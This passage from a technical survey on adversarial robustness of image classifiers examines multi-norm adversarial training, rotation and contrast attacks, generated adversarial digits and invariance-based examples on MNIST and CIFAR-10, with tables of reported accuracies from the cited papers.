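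On CIFAR-10 they used limits of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

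Compared with ℓ∞ training, MSD loses about two points of clean accuracy and three points of ℓ∞ accuracy, and gains 37 points against ℓ1 changes. Resistance to several norms therefore requires giving up much less accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. But MSD's lead over the other combined methods depends on the setting. With the wide network and smaller perturbation limits of Tramèr and Boneh, it reached 63.2% accuracy against the union, only 2.1 points more than their max objective.

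The ℓ2 attack adds little to this training. When Maini and colleagues removed it from MSD on MNIST, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only two points. A linear classifier shows why the other two norms might be enough. Attacks with limits ε∞ and ε1 lower its score by ε∞‖w‖₁ and ε1‖w‖∞, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest weight in absolute value. Because ‖w‖₂² is never more than ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, an ℓ2 change of length

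```
√(ε∞ · ε1)
```

can never lower the score by more than the stronger of the two attacks. This length is √(0.3 × 10) = 1.73 on MNIST, not far below the ℓ2 limit of 2, and √(0.03 × 12) = 0.6 on CIFAR-10, which is above the limit of 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits the CIFAR-10 table, in which all three combined methods are most robust in the ℓ2 norm.

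### When training on ℓ1 PGD fails

The CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ1 changes has just 7.9% accuracy against them. It kept 69.1% accuracy under the ℓ1 PGD attack used in training, only four points below its clean accuracy. The Pointwise Attack reduced this to 8.4%, and even random black and white pixels reduced it to 35.5%. Two versions of ℓ∞ PGD at the same limit left it with 29.8% and 0.6%, which also suggests that its gradients are unreliable.

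The network had evidently learned to make its training attack fail, as FGSM-trained networks do after catastrophic overfitting, although this attack took 50 steps rather than one. Maini and colleagues did not have this problem on MNIST, where the ℓ1-trained network kept 74.6% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD and 70.0% under all ℓ1 attacks.

ℓ1 training does not always fail on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network kept 66.2% accuracy in tests that included the Pointwise Attack. They used a wider network, a different ℓ1 attack and a limit of 7.8 instead of 12, and any of these differences could explain the better result. Training on other norms at the same time also seems to prevent the failure. The avg network of Maini and colleagues, trained at the same ℓ1 limit of 12, kept 54.0% accuracy both under ℓ1 PGD and under all ℓ1 attacks combined.

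## Rotations, contrast changes and other kinds of alteration

A digit shifted one pixel to the left is as easy to read as before, but where the edge of a stroke moves onto the background, a pixel can go from 0 to almost 1. That change is more than three times the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 used to train the 2017 MNIST network. The shift rarely fits within small limits in other norms either, because it changes many pixels by a large amount. Many other alterations that people barely notice also exceed these limits, so PGD training never includes them.

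### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked classifiers by rotating each image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, about 10% of its width. They filled the gaps at the edges with black. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

```
u' = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + a
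v' = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + b
```

The attacker therefore chooses only three numbers, the angle θ and the shifts a and b. Engstrom and colleagues searched for them in three ways:

- Grid search tries 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations.
- Gradient search starts from random values of the three numbers and takes 200 PGD steps to increase the loss.
- Worst-of-10 tries ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss.

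The table compares ordinary networks with ℓ∞ PGD-trained networks similar to those from 2017. "Random" is the accuracy after one random rotation and shift.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Random | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.7% | 88.0% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
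| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 80.2% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

PGD training gives almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it does harm on MNIST because it makes the network more vulnerable to shifts. When the grid search could only shift MNIST digits, the PGD-trained network kept 34.1% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary one. When it could only rotate them, the two were about equal, at 72.0% and 71.0% respectively. On CIFAR-10, PGD training made little difference to accuracy under either shifts or rotations, once the PGD-trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images is taken into account.

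The choice of search method affects measured accuracy even more than the training does. The PGD-trained MNIST network keeps 81.2% accuracy under gradient search but only 1.2% under grid search, so a test using only gradient search would miss most of the weakness. On all four networks, ten random guesses lower accuracy more than 200 gradient steps do.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images. The plots contain many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck, and on MNIST also large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. Mądry and colleagues had found peaks of nearly equal height for pixel changes, so it hardly mattered which one an attack reached, but this does not hold for rotations. The attack also has few directions in which to escape from a low peak, because it can adjust only three numbers (the angle and the horizontal and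 vertical shifts).

Grid search is possible because there are few choices. It skips angles between its 2-degree steps and shifts between its 1.5-pixel steps, so the true worst-case accuracy may be slightly lower than the table shows.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the errors occurred because rotation can move part of the image out of the frame. They trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with a black border wide enough to keep every part in view, and grid search still reduced an ordinary network to 6.55% accuracy.

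Training on rotated and shifted images helps far more against these alterations than PGD training does. With a random rotation and shift of every training image, accuracy under grid search rose to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with a random search in place of PGD, which trains on the worst of ten random transformations, raised it to 97.3% and 69.2%. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.3 points, to 91.3%. Classifying each test image by a vote over the network's predictions on several random transformations of it raised the best results further, to about 98% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

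An attacker can also rotate an image and then add an ℓ∞ change. The damage from the two changes is roughly additive, whereas Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing two norms gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes is largely separate from robustness to rotation.

### Changing the contrast before the attack

A contrast change is an even milder alteration than a rotation, and on its own it hardly affects accuracy. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed TRADES) combined it with an ordinary attack. They replaced every pixel x, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, with αx + β, then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the result, with the ℓ∞ limit measured from the changed image.

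On the usual scale from 0 to 1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.15 change black from 0 to 0.3 and leave white at 1, so the digit appears on a dark grey background. The MNIST challenge network lost nearly all its robustness on such images, although at every setting it still classified between 98.1% and 98.5% of them correctly, compared with 98.2% of the originals.

The table lists all of Zhang and colleagues' MNIST results, ordered by the highest value that the attacker can give a black pixel, which is the value of black after the contrast change plus the attack limit. They used both the full limit of 0.3 and a stricter limit of 0.3α, which shrinks with the contrast. The success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

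| Black | White | Attack limit | Highest value for a black pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.85% |
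| 0.20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98.60% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.55% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.95% |

The success rate never falls as this value rises, and the two settings that reach 0.40 have almost the same rate. A likely explanation is the threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh measured in a network trained the same way. After even a slight contrast change, the attacker can push the whole background past the filters' lower threshold of 0.3.

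Zhang and colleagues argue instead that adversarial training protects only images close to the training data. In their account, the contrast change moves an image into a "blind spot", a region that the training images do not cover, even though people would still recognise the digits in it as valid.

They measured how close each image was to the training data by feeding it to a network, taking the values in one of the last layers as a list of features, and averaging the distance to the five nearest training images. Attacks on unaltered test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) succeeded more often the further an image was from the training data. This held whether the features came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

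This is useful evidence about which unaltered images are vulnerable, though an image unlike any training image may just be harder to classify. Distance from the training data does not explain the MNIST contrast results well. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, the success rate at the full limit rose from 9.70% to 98.60%, but the distances barely changed. Zhang and colleagues say the difference is too small to detect such images reliably. They present this as a problem for screening out the attack, but it also counts against distance as the cause.

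They tried contrast changes only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they argue that no practical amount of data could cover a space with so many dimensions, and that about half of the test images already lie in blind spots. The wide gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this argument, but other causes of poor generalisation could also explain it.

### Retraining on altered images

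Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the training and test images in the same way and trained new networks on the altered training images. This ruled out the possibility that the network failed after a contrast change only because it had never seen grey backgrounds.

For MNIST, they replaced each pixel with the larger of its own value and the average of a square of pixels around it, which spreads grey around the strokes. They also made a version with every pixel rounded to black or white. For CIFAR-10, they pushed pixel values apart with the formula

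```
new x = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2
```

At p = 2 pixel values don't change, and at infinite p they all become 0 or 1. At p = 8, pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.17 and 0.83, so their difference grows from 0.2 to 0.67, while the attacker's limit stays at the usual 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
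|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
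| CIFAR-10, infinite p | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

At p = 8, an ordinary network is 1.7 points less accurate than on the original photographs, so the images have lost little of the information a classifier needs. Robust accuracy, however, rises by 35 points. Ding and colleagues used a single kind of PGD attack, so their robust accuracy figures may be too high, but a stronger attack is unlikely to remove a 35-point difference.

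They tested two explanations. The first is that a black or white pixel can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room. This restriction matters little, because accuracy at infinite p fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% when they let the attack leave the legal pixel range. The second is that moving pixel values apart also increases the distance between classes. To isolate this effect, they reduced the contrast of original and black-and-white MNIST until the average distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. The three versions still had robust accuracies of 94.6%, 98.6% and 91.3%, so distance cannot be the whole cause.

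On MNIST, grey pixels may account for much of the difference, because threshold filters protect them less well than black or white ones. Smoothing creates more grey pixels, and rounding removes them.

Ding and colleagues brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, as software does to correct exposure. Clean accuracy stayed almost constant after ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied considerably after PGD training. The same defence could therefore give quite different results on two datasets that show the same objects under different lighting.

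Ding and colleagues' results also weaken a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who considered Fashion-MNIST easier to defend than MNIST because attacks succeeded on only 6.4% of its images. Zhang and colleagues had limited perturbations to 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST but allowed 0.3 on MNIST. When Ding and colleagues used the MNIST training and attack settings for both datasets, they measured 65.3% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 95.1% on MNIST. Reducing the Fashion-MNIST images to black-and-white outlines raised robust accuracy to 86.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%.

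### Digits made from scratch

An attacker who does not have to start from a given image has still more freedom. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) trained a generative adversarial network to generate images of digits. Its generator turns a digit label and a list of random numbers (the code) into an image. A second network is trained to tell generated images from real ones, and a third part, the auxiliary classifier, is trained to recognise which digit an image shows.

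To attack a classifier, they asked the generator for a certain digit and adjusted the code z by gradient descent to minimise

```
L0 + λ1 · L1 + λ2 · L2
```

L0 is low when the attacked classifier returns the chosen wrong label. L1 is low when the code stays close to its random starting point, which keeps the search from producing the same image every time. L2 is low when the auxiliary classifier still classifies the image as the intended digit. L2 is only a rough safeguard, so Song and colleagues also had five people label each image and took the majority vote. In a trial with real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

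Song and colleagues made 100 images for each pair of intended digit and wrong label to attack the 2017 MNIST network, and report a success rate of 85.2%. At the time, the best published attack with small changes had succeeded on 10.4% of test images. Song and colleagues point out that the two rates are not directly comparable. A small-change attack has to fool the network on a fixed test image, while the generator can produce any image of the intended digit. Part of the failure rate comes from images that people could not read as the intended digit, and that part does not reflect the network's robustness.

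Other classifiers correctly classified most of the images that people had recognised. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training got 95.1% of them right, and an adversarially trained residual network got 93.7%. So most of the images were not inherently ambiguous. The search had found weaknesses specific to the network it attacked, and other networks presumably have weaknesses of their own. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel made the images transfer better, lowering the two accuracies to 78.3% and 84.9%.

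### Robustness to one kind of attack and another

A network may still gain some protection against attacks it was not trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. These photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. They trained 50-layer residual networks on five types of attack at a range of strengths, and tested each network on 32 attacks.

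Three of the five types of attack limit the change to the image's pixels, measured in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms respectively. A fourth limits the change to the frequency values that JPEG compression uses to describe an image. The fifth, the elastic attack, moves each pixel a short distance in a similar direction to its neighbours, so that the picture looks slightly stretched in places.

Training on the elastic attack transferred poorly. At high strengths, it improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced accuracy against every other type of attack. ℓ2 training did better overall than ℓ∞ training. Its accuracy was slightly lower against ℓ∞ attacks but higher against all the others.

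Kang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks at only one strength each can mislead. For example, comparing a weak ℓ1 attack with a strong elastic one would make the elastic attack look inherently harder to defend against. They recommend testing each type of attack over a range of strengths. The range should start where training on the attack barely reduces accuracy on clean images, and end where the attack greatly reduces accuracy even after such training, or where the images start to confuse people.

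In a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Their leaderboard, *MultiRobustBench*, ranks defences on these attacks. Besides attacks under the three norms, two kinds of JPEG attack and the elastic attack, they used a recolouring attack, a second attack that shifts pixels (StAdv) and an attack limited by perceptual distance, which the last part of this section explains.

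Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would be difficult to combine. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each network with a specialist, an 18-layer residual network trained on the attack in question at the strength in question. The competitiveness ratio is

```
100 × (accuracy of the defence under the attack)
    / (accuracy of the specialist under the attack)
```

Suppose a defence has 48% accuracy under one attack and the specialist has 60%. Under another attack, the defence has 2% and the specialist has 40%. The defence's ratios, as percentages, are 80 and 5, so its average is 42.5 and its worst case is 5. A defence can score above 100 on an attack if it uses a larger network or more data than the specialist.

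The best average accuracy over all the attacks was 67.76%, but the best worst-case accuracy was only 3.30%. For every network, therefore, at least one attack cut accuracy to 3.3% or less, below the 10% that guessing would give.

A network that called every CIFAR-10 image a frog would lead the worst-case ranking. It would be right on 10% of the images under any attack, and since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, it would score at least 10. The worst-case score still shows that each defence has a severe weakness somewhere, but a difference such as 2 versus 3 points is weak evidence of which defence is better.

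The ranking by average robustness is more informative. The top network had 88.87% clean accuracy and was trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks with additional data. The second, trained with TRADES on ℓ2 attacks alone and a million synthetic images, scored only 2.3 points lower on average robustness, although fewer than 3% of the test attacks resembled its training attack. A network can therefore become more robust on average to other attacks without training on more norms.

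Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to defend against overall. The highest average score against the elastic attack was 38.48, from a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks with extra data, and the highest against StAdv was 50.35.

In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues found that smaller networks often did better than larger ones on unfamiliar attacks. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because robustness to the elastic attack declined. Choices that help against the training attack can therefore make a network less robust to others, and testing against the training attack alone would not reveal this.

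### Noise, blur and fog

Adversarial training has mixed effects on robustness to common corruptions, which are changes such as noise, blur and fog that occur without an attacker. Yin and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that it improves robustness to corruptions that consist mostly of fine detail, such as noise, but reduces it for those that vary slowly across the image, such as fog and reduced contrast. A plausible reason is that PGD-trained networks learn to ignore fine patterns and depend more on coarse ones, which fog obscures.

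Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2022) that adversarial training is a strong baseline against corruptions when the limit on perturbation size during training is well chosen. A network tuned for the highest robust accuracy at ε = 8 is not necessarily the best choice for images degraded by bad weather.

Engstrom and colleagues tested random rotations and shifts, also with mixed results. On MNIST, PGD training lowered accuracy on the transformed images by six percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by less than three points, and the PGD-trained network kept 73% of its clean accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary network.

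### The stated threat model and attempts to widen it

The usual reply to these results is that a defence should be judged by the threat model its designers state. Song and colleagues accept this for a provable defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. Its guarantee covers 94.2% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, and people recognised 88.8% of the digits generated to fool it as the intended digit. Song and colleagues say that this does not break the defence, because the proof does not cover newly generated digits. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a contrast change lies outside the threat model of adversarial training.

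The 2017 experiments measured robustness to changes within an ℓ∞ limit, so errors on rotated digits do not change the MNIST network's accuracy of about 88% under the best ℓ∞ attacks. But that accuracy gives a user no reason to expect robustness against attackers who do not respect the limit. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a specially made one, which can have a different size and lettering as long as drivers recognise it. This attacker has no original image to stay close to, so an ℓ∞ limit does not describe the threat.

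One way to widen the threat model is to measure distance by how different two images look. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training for this purpose in 2021. According to Dai and colleagues, the method uses a distance called LPIPS, which compares the values that the two images produce in the layers of a pretrained network, such as AlexNet. This distance matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do, so a slight recolouring can count as a small change even if it alters every pixel.

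The attacker then looks for the highest loss within an LPIPS limit. One version of the attack works like PGD. Another replaces the fixed limit with a distance penalty, which it subtracts from the loss. Training uses a faster approximation of the second version.

Perceptual adversarial training gave networks some robustness to ℓp, recolouring and StAdv attacks that they had not seen in training. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, it scored highest of the 16 defences against StAdv and came second in the worst-case ranking, though with a worst-case score of only 3.04. Its clean accuracy was 71.58%, among the lowest on the leaderboard. LPIPS uses a network's features to approximate human perception, so an alteration that looks minor to people can still fall outside the training limit if it strongly affects those features.

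## Perturbations that change the true digit

A slightly rotated digit usually lies outside the ℓ∞ limit, although people still read it correctly. The limit can also allow changes that make people read the image as a different digit. A network trained to give the same answer for every allowed image will still label such an image as the original digit.

### From uniform grey to ε = 0.3

At a limit of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey image, because every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. A classifier has to give that image a single label, and the best choice is the most common digit, 1, so no classifier can have robust accuracy above 11.35% on the MNIST test set. Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to dispute a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7. Robust accuracy cannot be that high, so the FGSM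 attack used to measure it must have missed most of the changes that would have worked.

The grey-image argument does not apply at ε = 0.3. An attacker can make two images identical only if no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε, which is 0.6 here. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so an attacker cannot make any such pair identical at 0.3, but can do so for at least one pair at 0.4.

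A histogram in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) shows that most MNIST pixels are black or nearly white. A limit of ε = 0.3 per pixel therefore lets an attacker shrink the difference in brightness between background and stroke from 1 to 0.4. To turn a 3 into an 8, the attacker can close the gaps on the left with strokes of brightness 0.3 and dim the rest of the digit to 0.7. At ε = 0.4, the new strokes have a brightness of 0.4 and the old ones 0.6, which makes the 8 much more convincing.

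### Images made to change people's answers

Two papers by the same five researchers tested whether such changes work on people: Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied invariance-based adversarial examples, which change people's answer but not the network's. If f(x) is the network's answer and O(x) is the label people give, the two kinds of adversarial example are

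```
ordinary:          f(x') ≠ f(x),  O(x') = O(x),  ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε
invariance-based:  f(x') = f(x),  O(x') ≠ O(x),  ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε
```

In both cases the network classifies the original image correctly. The altered image must still show a recognisable digit, so a uniformly grey image does not count as an invariance-based example.

Someone can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes at a brightness of 0.49. The network that rounds every pixel to black or white erases those strokes, leaving the same 1 as before.

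For the ℓ∞ norm, the researchers made their images as follows:

1. Take a test image and choose a different digit as the target. For a 1, the target is always a 7 or a 4.
2. Find the training image of the target digit that matches the test image most closely, after trying small rotations, shifts, slants and changes of size.
3. Move every pixel of the test image towards its value in the match, by at most ε.

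The ℓ0 version keeps only the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters. It tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative network to find the result that looks most like a real digit. Successful images differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average. The procedure doesn't use the network under test, so the same images can test any network. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

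Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The table shows how often people read an altered image as a different digit.

| How the images were made | Limit | New digit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, ℓ0 | – | 55% |
| Automatically, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
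| Automatically, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they count an image as changed only if at least 70% of people agree on the new digit. But the 2019 paper reports only 48 such images out of 100 for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3. The higher figures of 55% and 21% probably count every image for which a new digit was the most common answer.

The usual measure of robust accuracy counts every answer other than the original label as an error. At ε = 0.3, a person who reads every digit correctly could therefore score at most about 74%, because an attacker editing the images by hand can make the other 26% look like different digits. The 2017 challenge network scores about 88% under the best known attacks, which is probably higher than such a person could score. The 74% estimate comes from around 50 images and has a standard error of about six points.

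### How often networks kept the old answer

The next table shows how often each network agreed with people on the successfully changed images. Every network classified 99% of unaltered images correctly.

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ∞ PGD training, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ℓ2 PGD training, ε = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
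| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

At its own training limit, the ℓ∞-trained network never agreed with people, while the ordinary network got about seven of about 21 images right. But that is a small sample, and in the 2019 paper the undefended network also got none of the ε = 0.3 images right. This column alone is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training causes the problem.

Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training limit rose. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues trained the 2017 architecture for *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) and also found a large drop. On the images made by hand, it agreed with people 80.0% of the time after ordinary training and 57.9% of the time after PGD training.

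A network proven to be robust can still give the original label when a perturbation has changed the digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had proved to have at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time.

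These two figures follow almost directly from the human study, because people saw a new digit in 37% of the images in the first set and 88% in the second, while the network nearly always kept its original answer. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even on images where that label has become wrong.

### Why one limit cannot prevent both errors

Suppose people judge a two-pixel image only by its first pixel, and say that it shows a stroke if that pixel is brighter than 0.5. They see no stroke in the image (0.4, 0.1). Raising the first pixel by 0.2 changes their answer, while raising the second by 0.6 does not.

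No ℓ∞ limit includes the harmless change without also including the meaningful one. Training with a limit of 0.1 covers neither, so the harmless change may still fool the network. If the limit is raised to 0.6, training covers both and teaches the network the wrong answer, "no stroke", for (0.6, 0.1).

Real images have the same problem. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), an ordinary attack changed up to 112 pixels of an MNIST image (14.29%), and people could still read most of the digits. Yet changing about 25 well-chosen pixels is enough to create a new digit. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 23.2. Barely visible noise on the same photograph had a larger norm, 24.3.

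A better measure of distance could reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so it could be used to classify every image correctly by comparing it with one example per class.

Only a limit that is too large forces a robust network to give wrong answers. A limit that is too small leaves some harmless changes uncovered, but the network may still classify those correctly. Robustness within one norm limit cannot guarantee that a network avoids both errors, but the argument does not show that every network must make one of them.

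### Why the conflict stays hidden in training

If MNIST contained a 3 and an 8 that differed by less than the perturbation limit, training would involve contradictory labels. MNIST has no such pairs because its digits are centred and tidy, so a network can learn features that are too robust.

Tramèr and colleagues show how this can happen with an artificial task. One feature is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. Another is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the label in general, but in the tidied training data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. An attacker who can change a feature by at most 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has nearly perfect robust accuracy on this data. But whenever the attacker reverses the first feature's sign, the true label changes, and the classifier usually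 keeps its old answer.

They suggest that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 may be such a feature. This count helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 can hardly alter it, because black pixels stay below 0.5 and white ones stay above. It is presumably much less useful for identifying handwritten digits in general.

Rotating and shifting the training images before the PGD attack should make features of this kind less useful. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as ε rose, as expected if robustness at large ε requires wrong answers. At large ε, however, these networks still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

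### Whether the method or the limit is to blame

Perturbations that change the true digit are mostly a problem with the ℓ∞ limit, since the min-max objective works with any set of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that captures how similar images look to people. They used the ℓ∞ limit as an approximation and called for better approximations.

Some definitions of robustness avoid the problem by referring to the true label. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a change is adversarial only if the true label stays the same. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) instead compares the classifier's prediction with the true label of the altered image. These definitions are sound, but using them in training requires knowing the true label of every altered image.

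On MNIST, a limit of 0.4 is clearly too large, and 0.3 is too large for roughly a quarter of the images. Jacobsen and colleagues ask researchers to choose limits carefully. They add that one limit may not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. One solution is to use a smaller limit. At 0.1, which Yang and colleagues list as typical for MNIST, strokes and background still differ by at least 0.8, so an attacker could change the digit only if it was already ambiguous.

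A smaller limit does not entirely remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that, on the changed digits, even networks trained at limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. Their network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under ordinary PGD at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an ordinary network to keep its old answer when the digit changed. Training at 0.2 never required it to keep that answer, so the fault here seems to lie with the method. However, the evidence comes from only a few dozen images.

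Training on both kinds of adversarial example improves robustness to one kind but reduces it to the other. Rauter and colleagues added 500 automatically generated invariance-based images, labeled by ten people, to PGD training at 0.3. The model's agreement with people on the handmade images rose from 57.9% to 71.0%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 88.9% to 79.0%.

### CIFAR-10 at ε = 8

The MNIST results are weak evidence about CIFAR-10, where the usual limit of 8 is a far smaller share of the pixel range than the MNIST limit. Neither study made invariance-based images for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that networks trained with a limit of 32 are too invariant, and cite work in which changes of 25 reliably fooled people.

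Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) state in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that the true label never changes within a limit of 8, sometimes becomes doubtful at 16 and often changes at 32. They support this with example images, not a human study. When they raised the limit in PGD training from 8 to 16, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to contradictory training labels, such as "frog" for an altered frog that looks partly like a deer, though a larger limit also makes the task harder in other ways. For such an image, their own method trains the network to match a mixture of its outputs for the original and for a more strongly attacked version, so the network may partly change its answer.

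The wide separation between CIFAR-10 classes does not guarantee that perturbations within the limit preserve the true class. MNIST training images with different labels are also more than 2ε apart at ε = 0.3, yet perturbations of that size could still make people see new digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that people classify only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, which casts doubt on the claim that a limit of 8 is safe. But the images that people misread in that study had also fooled the network, so they do not show a network keeping its old answer after the true class has changed.

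## Overfitting, more data and larger networks on CIFAR-10

Even if people misread a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images, that would explain less than a fifth of the 2017 network's errors under AutoAttack. Overfitting is the larger problem. The network learned to resist attacks on the training images but kept only about half of that robustness on new images.

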